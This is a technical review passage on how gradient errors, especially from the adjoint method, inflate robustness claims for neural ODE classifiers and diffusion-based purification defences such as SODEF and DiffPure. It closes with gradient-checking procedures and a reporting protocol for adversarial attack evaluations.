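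The two attacks may also have used different solver settings. Kang and colleagues used a fifth-order Runge–Kutta method with $T = 5$ but give no tolerance, and Lee and Kim give neither a solver nor a tolerance. Any difference probably matters little, because when Kang and colleagues tried five solvers on another SODEF model, clean accuracy ranged only from 95.00% to 95.20%, and accuracy under FGSM from 68.05% to 70.86%.

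There was already a sign of gradient masking in the original results, which list AutoAttack's four components separately.

| Attack | TRADES network | With SODEF |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 56.08% | 70.90% |
| PGD with targeted margin loss | 53.70% | 64.15% |
| FAB | 54.18% | 82.92% |
| Square Attack (no gradient) | 59.12% | 62.21% |
| All four combined | 53.69% | 57.76% |

Square Attack was the weakest of the four attacks on the TRADES network and the strongest on SODEF. The ODE block raised accuracy by 10 to 29 percentage points under the three gradient-based attacks, but by only 3 under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, Square Attack remained weaker than PGD, so the symptom of a gradient-free attack beating gradient-based ones depends on the norm.

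Kang and colleagues also varied $T$ on a CIFAR-10 model without adversarial training, using an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. The change is abrupt.

| $T$ | PGD with cross-entropy | Square Attack | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.59% | 80.30% | 3.34% |
| 6 | 12.59% | 80.62% | 4.52% |
| 7 | 73.05% | 81.30% | 24.22% |
| 8 | 92.41% | 80.86% | 80.16% |

Gradient attacks fooled the model on almost every image at $T = 5$, but at $T = 8$ they did worse than Square Attack, which uses random search. Square Attack is weak here, so its flat results don't rule out some gain in robustness. But nearly all of the rise from 3% to 80% comes from the gradient attacks failing, so 80% is not a credible estimate of robust accuracy.

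### Attacking SODEF without its gradient

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) had already reached the same ranking in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* without differentiating the ODE block. They attacked the TRADES network alone and then tested SODEF on the altered images. On 1,000 images at 8/255, accuracy was 53.9% for the TRADES network and 52.2% for SODEF. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, the accuracies were 59.1% and 58.2%.

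Kang and colleagues had also tried a transfer attack, for which their code repository reports 61.94%. The difference comes from an AutoAttack default that returns the original image whenever the attack fails to fool the network it targets. Since the TRADES network resists most attacks, most of the transferred images were unaltered. Croce and colleagues reproduced this effect and got 60.9%. They then switched to AutoAttack's step-halving PGD, which keeps the altered image with the highest loss even if the TRADES network still classifies it correctly. They ran it for 100 iterations with each of three losses and counted a success if any resulting image fooled SODEF.

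The 1.7-point margin shows that the reported four-point gain was not real, but it is only 17 images out of 1,000, too few to show that SODEF does harm. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) also finds that SODEF lowers worst-case robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

This agreement makes Lee and Kim's result more believable, because errors in the ODE gradient cannot affect a transfer attack. It also means SODEF's robustness claim would have failed even if nobody had noticed the adjoint method.

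### DiffPure and its case for the adjoint method

The largest measured differences come from DiffPure, a diffusion-based purification defence that Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed. It first mixes the image with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$,

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon ,$$

where $\alpha$ decreases as the noise time $t^*$ increases. It then removes the noise by solving a stochastic differential equation from $t^*$ back to 0,

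$$dx = -\tfrac12\beta(t)\big[x + 2 s_\theta(x,t)\big]dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar w ,$$

and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Here $\beta(t)$ sets the noise level, $d\bar w$ is fresh random noise, and the network $s_\theta$ estimates the direction in which noisy images become more probable. On CIFAR-10 with $t^* = 0.1$, the solver takes 100 steps of 0.001 with the Euler–Maruyama method, which is Euler's method with a random term in each step.

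Researchers had tested earlier purification defences only with black-box attacks or crude approximate gradients, which prevented a fair comparison with adversarially trained networks. Nie and colleagues therefore wanted gradients through the whole purification process, and they used the adjoint method because direct backpropagation took too much memory. Under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, their defence, DiffPure, had a robust accuracy of 70.64% at 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best comparable network trained without extra data.

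They gave three arguments that the gradients were sound. The first is a test on one-dimensional Gaussian data, for which the exact derivative of the denoised value with respect to the noisy one is known:

$$\frac{\partial x(0)}{\partial x(t^*)} = \frac{\sigma_0^2\sqrt{\alpha}}{1-\alpha+\sigma_0^2\alpha},$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the clean data. For five variances between 0.01 and 1, the relative error of the adjoint gradient fell steadily as the steps got shorter. Second, reducing the step size from 0.001 to 0.0001 barely changed robust accuracy. Third, Square Attack alone left 85.42%, more than the full AutoAttack, which they took as evidence against gradient masking.

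The Gaussian test is easier than the real problem. For Gaussian data, the ideal $s_\theta$ is linear in $x$, so the Jacobian depends on time but not on the state. Errors in the recovered states therefore cannot affect the gradient, as in the ACA paper's toy test. The Gaussian test also compares the adjoint gradient with the ideal derivative, not the deployed solver's derivative.

The gradient equation in Nie and colleagues' paper also has a sign error. For data of variance 1, it gives a derivative of about 1.056 instead of 0.947. Their experiments used torchsde, which derives the adjoint equation itself, and their numerical test converged to the right value, so the error is probably only in the printed equation.

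### The re-evaluation of DiffPure

Lee and Kim could not fit the computation graph of 100 denoising steps into memory, so they computed the gradient through a surrogate with 20 steps of size 0.005 and tested each altered image on the full defence. Their main attack was PGD with 200 iterations, averaging the gradient over 20 draws of the noise at each iteration (expectation over transformation, or EOT). On 512 images, this attack left 74.38% robust accuracy with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the surrogate.

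The 27.5 points are not all due to the gradient alone, as a comparison with AutoAttack shows.

| Attack on DiffPure | Adjoint gradient | Surrogate gradient |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 70.64% | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT, 200 iterations | 74.38% | 46.84% |

A better gradient lowered accuracy by nearly 28 points under PGD and by 7 points under AutoAttack, though the two AutoAttack figures were not measured in the same way. Nie and colleagues, who reported the adjoint figure, ran two versions of AutoAttack and gave the lower result, while Lee and Kim ran the version for random defences. PGD looked weaker than AutoAttack with the adjoint gradient, so an evaluator who compared the attacks using only that gradient would have wrongly chosen AutoAttack.

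Lee and Kim ran AutoAttack for 100 iterations, half as many as PGD, which may explain part of its weakness. Its step-size rule may also contribute, because it compares losses between iterations and the noise makes those losses fluctuate.

The strength of a surrogate attack depends on how coarse the surrogate is. Lee and Kim tried several step sizes on DiffPure and on a variant that replaces the stochastic equation with the probability-flow ODE,

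$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\tfrac12\beta(t)\big[x + s_\theta(x,t)\big].$$

This ODE produces the same distribution of images at each time but adds no noise along the way, so the only randomness left is the noise the defence adds at the start.

| Defence | Gradient | Steps in the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, 100 steps | adjoint | 100 | 74.38% |
| | surrogate | 20 | 46.84% |
| | surrogate | 10 | 50.12% |
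| | surrogate | 4 | 62.93% |
| Probability-flow ODE, 10 steps | adjoint | 10 | 70.47% |
| | backpropagation through the solver | 10 | 35.96% |
| | surrogate | 4 | 36.41% |

On DiffPure, finer surrogates gave stronger attacks, so the exact gradient might lower accuracy below 46.84%. But when Lee and Kim doubled $t^*$, using more denoising steps in the attack sometimes made it weaker.

The probability-flow rows give the paper's cleanest comparison of the two gradients. Both gradients are tested with the same defence, attack and number of steps. The denoising is an ordinary differential equation containing a neural network, and backpropagation is exact for each draw of the starting noise. In these rows, the adjoint method overstated robust accuracy by 34.5 percentage points.

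### Why the adjoint gradient may have failed

It is odd that a surrogate with only four steps matched the exact gradient while a ten-step adjoint solve did so badly. A calculation with Gaussian data suggests an explanation. Along a direction in which clean images have standard deviation $\sigma_0$, the Jacobian of the probability-flow ODE is

$$J(t) = \tfrac12\beta(t)\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}-1\Big),$$

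where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance after noise has been added up to time $t$. With Euler's method, each denoising step of size $h$ multiplies a small perturbation by $1 - hJ(t)$, with $t$ at the noisy end of the step. An Euler solution of the adjoint equation uses the clean end instead. Over ten steps the two products share nine factors. The tenth is evaluated at $t = 0.1$ for the deployed model and at $t = 0$ for the adjoint method.

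If $\sigma_0$ is small, $J(0)$ is enormous, because the noise has all gone and $1/\sigma_0^2$ remains. With the usual schedule $\beta(t) = 0.1 + 19.9t$, the derivatives are:

| $\sigma_0$ | Deployed model, 10 steps | Adjoint, 10 steps | Surrogate, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.272 | 0.281 | 0.236 |
| 0.01 | 0.041 | −0.182 | 0.047 |

All three derivatives roughly agree in directions where images vary a lot, but in directions where images vary little, the adjoint derivative has the wrong sign and is more than four times too large. These directions can therefore outweigh the useful part of the gradient. The surrogate never evaluates the Jacobian at $t = 0$ and stays close to the deployed model. Since $J$ depends only on time in this example, the error comes entirely from inconsistency, and storing the forward states would not remove it.

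The same calculation for DiffPure's stochastic equation, which uses steps of 0.001, gives the wrong sign when $\sigma_0$ is below 0.01. The smallest standard deviation in Nie and colleagues' Gaussian test was 0.1, where the effect is negligible.

This toy model assumes Euler's method and a network that has learned the steep slope near $t = 0$, but it does fit another puzzling result. Nie and colleagues also attacked a probability-flow version of their defence with AutoAttack and measured 39.86%, far below Lee and Kim's adjoint figure of 70.47% and close to their exact one. Nie and colleagues state that they used steps of 0.001 in all experiments, a tenth the size of Lee and Kim's. At that step size, the adjoint derivative for $\sigma_0 = 0.01$ is half the correct value but has the right sign. Other differences could also explain the result, since Nie and colleagues took the lower result from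 two versions of AutoAttack, one of which includes Square Attack. Either way, an adjoint attack on this defence can be nearly as good as an exact one or almost useless, depending on the settings.

Faulty code could have contributed too. Kassis and colleagues attribute DiffPure's earlier robustness results to flawed backpropagation and to the way researchers evaluated it. Unlike a discretisation error, a coding error need not shrink with the step size, which would fit Nie and colleagues' observation that steps ten times shorter hardly changed their result.

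### Conclusions that changed with the gradient

The new gradients lowered DiffPure's score and reversed its ranking against adversarially trained networks. Nie and colleagues had reported DiffPure five points ahead of such networks. In Lee and Kim's tests, an adversarially trained network with the same classifier architecture scored 66.01% under PGD, 19 points higher than DiffPure.

Lee and Kim found that purification makes an adversarially trained classifier less robust, the opposite of what the earlier work had reported. One such classifier scored 69.03% alone, 58.24% behind a purifier with $t^* = 0.1$, and 52.97% with $t^* = 0.2$.

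Design choices inside a defence can be misjudged in the same way. GDMP, another purification method, steers the denoising so that the result stays similar to the input image. Its original evaluation used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence in the forward pass but replaces it with a simpler function, usually the identity, in the backward pass.

| Guidance in GDMP | BPDA | Surrogate gradient |
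|---|---|---|
| None | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared error | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 74.02% | 6.88% |

The surrogate attack shows that guidance destroys most of the robustness, whereas BPDA measures no difference. BPDA leaves out the extra paths that guidance opens from the input image to the loss.

Exact gradients also give results that other groups can reproduce. The developers of ADP, a purification method with few enough steps for direct backpropagation, reported 69.71% robust accuracy with BPDA. Croce and colleagues backpropagated through the whole process and measured 33.7%, using ten iterations with 200 noise draws each. Lee and Kim got nearly the same result, 33.48%, with 200 iterations and 20 draws. The robust accuracy of DISCO, which predicts a clean value for every pixel, dropped from 47.18% under BPDA to zero under its full gradient.

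### Later attacks on DiffPure

Later attacks changed several things at once, which makes the gradient's effect harder to isolate. *DiffAttack* combines memory-saving backpropagation with a new loss. The loss is meant to push the intermediate denoised images away from their correct values, so that the attack gets a useful signal along the whole chain and not only from its end. Together, the better gradients and the new loss lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points compared with earlier adaptive attacks.

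Kassis and colleagues also object to how attacks are scored. Most evaluations purify the final altered image once and count a success or a failure. DiffPure draws new noise every time, so this measures one random outcome. Suppose the defence misclassifies a certain altered image in 30% of draws. A single test has a 70% chance of counting that image as robust, but an adversary who can submit it ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one misclassification. Whether an evaluator should count the image as broken depends on how many attempts the threat model allows, not on the gradient. Two papers can therefore report different robust accuracies for the same altered images.

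A robust accuracy for DiffPure means little unless it is reported with the gradient method, the number of attack iterations, and the numbers of noise draws per iteration and in the final test, because the noise affects both the attack and the test.

### Enough to break a model, not enough to vouch for one

A confirmed adversarial example is valid even if the gradient used to find it was inaccurate. Croce and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a partial gradient was enough to reject a defence. The defence adjusts a network's internal activations by running an optimisation for each image, but they ignored the optimisation and differentiated only the final forward pass. At a budget of 2/255, attacking with this partial gradient cut accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and a better version of PGD with the same gradient cut it to 5.6%.

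Lee and Kim's surrogate gradient likewise refutes DiffPure's claimed robust accuracy of 70.64%. Their attack reduces it to 46.84%, so the claim is too high whatever the exact gradient would have given.

The same reasoning does not support the defence that Lee and Kim propose in the second half of their paper. It purifies each image eight times, using 470 denoising steps in total, and they report 55.82% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They tried six surrogates and sensibly reported the lowest result, which came from a surrogate with seven denoising steps. The highest was 62.73%. Apart from sampling error, the true robust accuracy can't be much higher than 55.82%, but it could be far lower. A spread of seven points among six rough approximations gives little reason to think that the best of them is close to the exact gradient. Attacks using BPDA left robust accuracy at 88.40% on the same defence,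 which would have been much more misleading.

There is little evidence for deterministic neural ODE classifiers. None of the attacks on neural ODEs in the earlier sections has separate results for adjoint and backpropagated gradients on the same trained model. The only comparison is for SODEF, where the difference is 8.5 percentage points, but it relies on one new measurement and the tolerance is unknown. The probability-flow defence is closer to a neural ODE classifier than DiffPure is, but it starts with random noise, and its dynamics become unusually steep near the end of the solve. Its 34.5-point difference shows how large the error can get, but it is not an estimate for a classifier with mild dynamics and a tight tolerance, where the two gradients may agree almost perfectly.

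## Checking the gradient and running the attack

A tester can check whether a model's gradients are good enough before spending much computation on an attack. The checks take a few dozen forward solves and a few backward passes, and a reviewer can ask to see the results. Kia (2026), in *From Inverse Problems to Adjoint Gradients*, explains that nobody should skip the checks because an optimiser with a faulty gradient usually keeps running and making some progress, so the fault looks like a hard problem. In an attack, the same fault makes the model look robust.

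### Recording what the deployed model runs

The tester starts by writing down everything that affects the output:

- the solver, the end time $T$, and the fixed step size or the absolute and relative tolerances;
- the first step size, any limits on step size, and the maximum number of steps;
- the numerical precision, including any reduced-precision matrix multiplication;
- whether the network is in evaluation mode, and the batch size if images share their steps;
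- every random element and its distribution.

The solver's step limit is easy to overlook. If an altered image makes the dynamics so fast that the solver reaches this limit, the code may raise an error or return invalid numbers, and the scoring script may then count the image as either correctly or incorrectly classified. The tester should decide beforehand how to count such images.

Whether an attack works can depend on the solver tolerance. In *Defending Neural ODE Image Classifiers from Adversarial Attacks with Tolerance Randomization*, Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues trained classifiers with Dopri5 at a tolerance of $10^{-3}$ and ran the Carlini–Wagner attack at the same tolerance. They then classified the altered images at tolerances between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-1}$. The images fooled the model most often at $10^{-3}$. At the loosest tolerances, accuracy on the altered CIFAR-10 images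 rose to about 60%, while accuracy on the originals stayed near 90%.

When the attack and the model used the same tolerance, the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image at all five tolerances from $10^{-4}$ to 1, so loosening the tolerance does not make the model robust. The Carlini–Wagner attack keeps perturbations small, so its images lie just past the decision boundary, and a small change in the solver can make the model classify them correctly again.

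### Finite differences

The basic test compares the gradient $\hat g$ with the actual change in the loss along a direction $v$:

$$D(s) = \frac{L(x+sv)-L(x-sv)}{2s}, \qquad e(s) = \frac{|D(s)-\hat g^\top v|}{|\hat g^\top v|}.$$

Kia recommends trying step lengths $s$ from $10^{-1}$ down to $10^{-9}$ in double precision. If the gradient is correct, $e(s)$ first falls as $s^2$ because the central difference becomes more accurate. It reaches a minimum of about $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-10}$, then rises because the computer is subtracting two nearly equal losses. The curve is a V on logarithmic axes. If the gradient is wrong, $e(s)$ levels off instead.

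In single precision, the best step length is about 0.004, or one brightness level, and the error cannot fall much below $10^{-5}$. A step that long can also switch many ReLU units on or off. The tester should therefore run the check on a double-precision copy of the model, even if the deployed model uses single precision.

The error of an adjoint gradient typically levels off at a value that depends on the solver's step size. In the earlier example with $f(z) = -z^2$, the full adjoint method with Euler steps gives an error of 180% for one step, 64% for two, 27% for four and 13% for eight, however small $s$ is. Kia describes this pattern as characteristic of an adjoint equation with its own discretisation, where only shorter solver steps lower the plateau. A reversed sign in an otherwise correct gradient gives an error of 200%.

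The direction $v$ determines which errors the test can detect. If the entries of $v$ are randomly $+1$ or $-1$, the root-mean-square gap between the predicted and actual derivatives is the Euclidean length of the gradient error. A few such directions therefore measure the overall error but can miss a fault confined to a few pixels with small gradients. Another useful choice is $v = \operatorname{sign}(\hat g)$, the direction in which PGD will move. If $D(s)$ is near zero or negative along this direction, a small PGD step will not raise the loss.

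The test also needs a gradient that isn't close to zero. On a clean image that the model classifies very confidently, the cross-entropy gradient can be too small for a meaningful comparison. Using a margin between logits instead avoids this and tests the same solver code. The tester should repeat the check on images from the middle and end of an attack, since Onken and Ruthotto's adjoint gradient passed at one training iteration and failed ten iterations later. These checks don't require access to the gradient code, so a reviewer can run them on a released model.

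### When the number of steps changes

Finite differences can also be wrong themselves. The earlier adaptive example solved $dz/dt = -z$ with a controller that accepts a first step of 0.4 if $z_0$ is at most 0.5625 and rejects it otherwise. At $z_0 = 0.562$ the deployed model's derivative is 0.54, but the measured value depends on $s$:

| Step length $s$ | $D(s)$ |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.86 |
| 0.001 | 3.48 |
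| 0.0001 | 0.54 |

The two longer steps cross the threshold, so they include the jump in the output. A tester who tried only $s = 0.001$ would reject a correct gradient. Logging the solver's accepted and rejected steps at $x+sv$ and $x-sv$ reveals the problem, because the two logs differ.

Spurio Mancini checks gradients on a frozen time grid, perturbing the inputs inside a replay of the recorded steps so that both sides of the comparison differentiate the same computation. This confirms that the code is correct for those steps. It doesn't measure the error from treating the step sizes as constants, so the tester should also run the check on the adaptive model.

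If the two checks disagree, varying the tolerance helps explain why. *Introducing sapphire* (2026), a paper on a galaxy formation model, compares automatic differentiation with finite differences at four tolerances from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-12}$ and six step lengths, and notes that finite differences may need a much tighter tolerance to reach the same accuracy. If a classifier's gradient fails at the deployed tolerance but passes at a tighter one, the gradient code is probably correct and the deployed function is uneven at the scale of $s$.

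### Forward mode against reverse mode

Forward-mode differentiation carries a perturbation $v$ through the solver and returns $Mv$, where $M$ is the derivative of the final state with respect to the starting state. Reverse mode starts from a vector $w$ at the output and returns $M^\top w$. Whatever $v$ and $w$ are,

$$w^\top (Mv) = (M^\top w)^\top v .$$

In double precision, Kia expects the two sides to agree to about one part in $10^{14}$. The test needs no step length, and it can locate a fault. If a single solver step passes but the whole solve fails, the likely cause is the order or timing of the steps. *Adjoints and Automatic (Algorithmic) Differentiation in Computational Finance* (2011) likewise states that forward and reverse gradients should match to machine precision. It also suggests using complex numbers to avoid the rounding error of finite differences. That works for smooth activations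 on a frozen grid, but ReLU and the controller's comparisons have no natural complex version.

Comparing the two modes misses mistakes that they share. The test passes if the code blocks a path from the input to the loss in both modes, or if both differentiate ten steps when the deployed model takes 100. Kia lists a wrong sign in the adjoint equation as another error that this test misses and finite differences catch.

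The modes can also disagree without a coding error. According to *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024), forward mode through an adaptive solver can give wrong derivatives of the ODE's solution unless the step-size controller also counts the error in the derivatives. A library that counts this error may take different steps in forward mode than the deployed model does, so the tester should compare the modes on a frozen grid.

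### How much a wrong sign costs

If the tester has both an exact solver gradient $g$ and a cheaper one $\hat g$, such as an adjoint or surrogate gradient, the useful question is how much attack strength the cheaper one loses. Suppose all $d$ components of $g$ have the same magnitude $m$, and $\hat g$ has the wrong sign on a share $p$ of them. A sign step of size $\varepsilon$ then raises the loss, to first order, by

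$$\varepsilon m d\,(1-p) - \varepsilon m d\,p = \varepsilon m d\,(1-2p).$$

If every sign were correct, the gain would be $\varepsilon m d$, so the errors multiply it by $1-2p$. With 10% of the signs wrong, the step keeps 80% of its gain, and with 25% wrong it keeps half. At 50% the gain is zero, and above that the step lowers the loss.

Real gradients have components of very different sizes, but the same formula holds if $p$ is replaced by the wrong components' share of $\sum_i |g_i|$. For an $\ell_2$ attack, the fraction of the gain that remains is the cosine of the angle between $g$ and $\hat g$.

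These two measures can give very different results. Take a CIFAR-10 image in which 31 of the 3,072 gradient components have magnitude 100 and the other 3,041 have magnitude 1. If $\hat g$ is right on the large components but has the wrong sign on all the small ones, the cosine is still 0.98. The wrong components make up 49.5% of the total magnitude, however, so an $\ell_\infty$ sign step achieves only 1% of the gain it would have with the correct signs. A tester should report the cosine for $\ell_2$ attacks and the magnitude-weighted sign agreement for $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

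The effect of sign errors also depends on whether they persist across iterations. If each sign is wrong at random with probability 0.4 in every iteration, a pixel still moves in the right direction by $0.2\alpha$ per iteration on average. With $\alpha = \varepsilon/4$, it covers the distance $\varepsilon$ in about 20 iterations. If the signs are wrong for the same 40% of pixels every time, those pixels move to the wrong edge of the budget and stay there, however many iterations are run. Comparing the gradients at several points along the attack distinguishes the two cases.

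When the adjoint and solver gradients disagree, either could be wrong. *Correcting Auto-Differentiation in Neural-ODE Training* (2023) found that automatic differentiation of some solvers produces gradients with severe artificial oscillations, and it describes the gradients from two others, Ralston's and Nyström's methods, as completely wrong. The paper judges these gradients against the true gradient of the underlying ODE. Comparing both gradients with finite differences on the deployed model shows which one matches the function under attack, and running the attack with each shows which is more useful.

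### Recovering the starting state

For the adjoint method, the tester can also integrate the state backwards and compare the recovered starting state with the true one. This check is only a rough guide, because the gradient can be inconsistent even when the recovery is accurate, and a poor recovery is harmless if the dynamics are linear. The decisive test is to recompute the gradient using stored states and compare the directions of the two gradients.

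### Forward sensitivities for small states

A tester can avoid the backward pass if the state is small. A perturbation $\delta$ of the state evolves as $d\delta/dt = J(z(t))\,\delta$, and the adjoint equation follows from this. Solving the perturbation equation alongside the state, starting from the identity matrix, gives the whole matrix $P = dz(T)/dz(0)$ in one forward run.

Unlike the adjoint method, this method needs no reconstructed states, so strong contraction does not make it unstable. If the solver applies the same Runge–Kutta steps to both equations, $P$ is also the exact derivative of those steps. In the one-step Euler example, $P$ is $1 + 0.75\times(-2) = -0.5$, which is the deployed model's derivative, while the adjoint method gave 0.625.

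The drawback is the size of the matrix. A state with 196 entries needs a matrix of about 38,000 numbers, while a state of 64 channels with $32\times32$ values needs one of 4.3 billion, or 16 GiB in single precision. The method therefore suits defences with small states, such as the version of SODEF whose ODE block acts on ten features.

Jaroudi, Malý and colleagues (2022) based an attack on this idea in *Standalone Neural ODEs with Sensitivity Analysis*. Their classifier is a single neural ODE with no feature extractor or final layer. It takes $14\times14$ MNIST images as 196-dimensional states and uses the first ten entries of the final state as class scores. The Euler version has 150 steps.

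Suppose the model puts an image in class $j$, and the attacker wants class $i$. Let $z_i$ and $z_j$ be the two scores and $P_i$ and $P_j$ the matching rows of $P$. The attack asks for $\kappa$ times the new score of class $i$ to reach the new score of class $j$, where $\kappa \le 1$ sets a safety margin. If the model were linear, the smallest perturbation that achieves this would be

$$\xi = \frac{(z_j-\kappa z_i)\,(\kappa P_i - P_j)^\top}{\|\kappa P_i - P_j\|^2}.$$

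Each iteration of the untargeted attack works as follows:

1. Solve for the final state and for $P$ at the current image.
2. Compute the length of $\xi$ for every wrong class, and choose the class with the shortest.
3. Move a fixed distance, 0.06 in the experiments, in the direction of $\xi$.
4. Return any invalid pixel values to the allowed range and classify the new image.

The attack stops when the class changes, or after 15 iterations. Choosing the target again each time worked about as well as running nine separate targeted attacks, and was about nine times faster.

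The safety margin relies on the scores being positive. If $z_i = -2$, $z_j = -1.9$ and $\kappa = 0.9$, then $\kappa z_i$ exceeds $z_j$ although class $j$ still has the higher score. An attacker who adapts the method to ordinary logits should instead require a fixed difference between the two scores.

With the same step length and number of iterations, the attack beat PGD on most of the residual networks that Jaroudi and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent. It did not beat PGD on most of the neural ODEs they trained with a conjugate gradient method, and PGD with steps of 0.6 beat it on most of them. The original comparison put PGD at a disadvantage, because fifteen steps of 0.06 can move an image by at most 0.9.

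Backpropagation through the same Euler steps gives the same derivatives as forward sensitivities, so these results do not show that forward sensitivities give better gradients. With $\kappa = 1$, the direction of $\xi$ is the gradient of the margin between two classes. Backpropagation needs only ten backward sweeps to get the rows for all ten classes, while the sensitivity equation carries 196 columns through every step, although Jaroudi and colleagues prefer the sensitivity equation on computational grounds. For an attacker, the sensitivity equation is mainly useful as an independent check on a backward pass.

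The matrix $P$ also gives the largest factor by which the ODE block stretches a small perturbation. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* uses the corresponding exponent as a local indicator of vulnerability in the Euclidean norm. A small value at the original image doesn't certify robustness, because sensitivity can be much greater nearer the decision boundary.

### The attack protocol

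With a gradient that passes these checks, the tester can run the attack:

1. Run PGD from the original image and from several random points within the budget, once with cross-entropy and once with a margin loss.
2. Increase the number of iterations until robust accuracy stops falling.
3. For a randomised model, average the gradient over several draws in each iteration.
4. Transfer altered images from copies of the model with different solver settings.
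5. Run a gradient-free attack.
6. Classify every altered image with the deployed model, and count an original as robust only if all the attacks failed on it.

Random starts and a second loss protect against a gradient that vanishes at the original image, as may have happened with SOBlock. The number of iterations times the step size should be at least $2\varepsilon$, so that a pixel starting at one end of its allowed range can reach the other.

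The attack code also needs checking. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found that many implementations return the last image on the attack path even if it is not adversarial, and so discard successes from earlier iterations. Saving every image that the deployed model misclassifies prevents this. The same paper treats an attack that has not converged as a separate failure, so the tester should plot the loss and check whether it is still rising at the end.

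*ADBM* shows how to test whether an attack has converged. Its attack on DiffPure uses exact gradients with 200 PGD iterations and 20 noise draws per iteration, and leaves 45.83% robust accuracy. Doubling the draws gave 45.64% and doubling the iterations gave 46.16%, both within the random variation between runs. The attack evaluates the denoising network 400,000 times per image. The paper justifies this much computation by noting that stronger attacks have later broken many defences that initially looked robust.

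In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim recommend testing randomised purification defences with PGD and averaged gradients rather than AutoAttack. Averaging also applies to neural ODEs with random solver settings. Carrara and colleagues proposed a detector that classifies each image 20 times at random tolerances and rejects it unless enough results agree. When all 20 had to agree, the CIFAR-10 detector accepted 92.5% of clean images and only 15% of adversarial ones, but the attacker in this test did not know about the detector. An informed attacker would average the gradient of a margin loss over the same range of tolerances and continue until all the results agreed on one wrong class. Carrara and colleagues expect this to require a large attack budget but left the experiment for future work.

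Transfer attacks are most useful between copies of a network with the same weights. A copy that uses fixed steps or a tighter tolerance computes nearly the same function and avoids most of the jumps caused by the step-size controller. Transfer from a separately trained network is a weaker test because the two networks may have different vulnerabilities.

The gradient-free attack needs enough queries to be a serious test. Huang and colleagues ran SPSA for 20 iterations with 32 samples each, or 1,280 forward solves per image if each sample takes two. That was enough to show that SOBlock was vulnerable, but if the attack had failed at that budget, it would have been weak evidence of robustness.

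### Reading the warning signs

Athalye and colleagues' five symptoms are still the usual starting point. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) uses seven checks, one of which is that more iterations should make an attack more successful.

*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) gives an example of a defence that passes these checks. Its accuracy was 76.81% under one PGD step, 44.83% under 40 steps, and 70.13% on transferred PGD images. For images on which PGD had failed, none of 100,000 random points within the budget was adversarial. Accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew, to 8.12% at 64/255 and zero with no limit.

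The paper concludes that its method does not use gradient masking, but these checks cannot establish that. AutoAttack reduced the same model's accuracy to 39.43%, so PGD with 40 steps overstated its robustness by more than five percentage points even though the model passed every check. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) objects that checklists give no information about how the loss surface has changed, and argues for measuring masking directly.

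With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier must give all these copies the same label, so its true robust accuracy on ten equally common classes is at most 10%. An attack that leaves 30% accuracy at this budget has therefore failed, and its results at smaller budgets should be treated with suspicion too.

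With the adjoint method, another sign of gradient error is that measured robust accuracy changes with the backward tolerance. That tolerance affects only the gradient, so the deployed model and its true robust accuracy stay the same. If tightening it lowers measured robust accuracy from 60% to 50%, gradient error accounted for at least those ten points. If measured accuracy doesn't change, the adjoint solve may have converged, but to the gradient of the ideal model, which can still differ from the deployed model's gradient.

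| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-difference error levels off, and the level falls with shorter solver steps | The adjoint equation has its own discretisation | Backpropagate through the accepted steps |
| Finite-difference estimate jumps as $s$ changes | The controller accepts different steps on the two sides | Compare the step logs; repeat on a frozen grid |
| Forward and reverse modes disagree on a frozen grid | A cut graph or a step replayed incorrectly | Test one solver step at a time |
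| Gradient direction changes when stored states replace recovered ones | Reconstruction error | Use checkpoints |
| Robust accuracy changes with the backward tolerance | Inaccurate adjoint solve | Use the solver's own gradient |
| Gradient is zero with cross-entropy but not with a margin loss | Saturated probabilities | Attack with the margin loss |
| A gradient-free attack beats PGD | Wrong, vanishing or noisy gradient | Repeat the gradient checks on attacked images, then rerun PGD |
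| Accuracy exceeds chance at a budget of 0.5 | Failed attack | Check the gradient; add restarts and longer steps |
| Altered images work on a copy but not on the deployed model | Different solver settings, or images too close to the boundary | Match the settings; continue past the boundary |
| More iterations or noise draws still lower accuracy | The attack has not converged | Continue until the result is stable |

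### What a robustness claim should report

A reader can judge a claim about a neural ODE's robustness if the paper gives:

- the deployed settings listed at the start of this section, and how the scoring treats a failed solve;
- the library, its version and the function that computed the gradient, including whether it treats step sizes as constants and, for an adjoint solve, the backward solver and tolerance;
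- the lowest finite-difference error on clean and on attacked images, and the weighted sign agreement or cosine if the attack used an approximate gradient;
- the norm, budget, losses, step size, iterations, restarts and noise draws;
- accuracy under each attack separately and under all of them combined, with the number of test images;
- for a randomised model, how many times the final test classified each image and what counted as a success;
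- the code and the altered images, so that others can run them through the deployed model.
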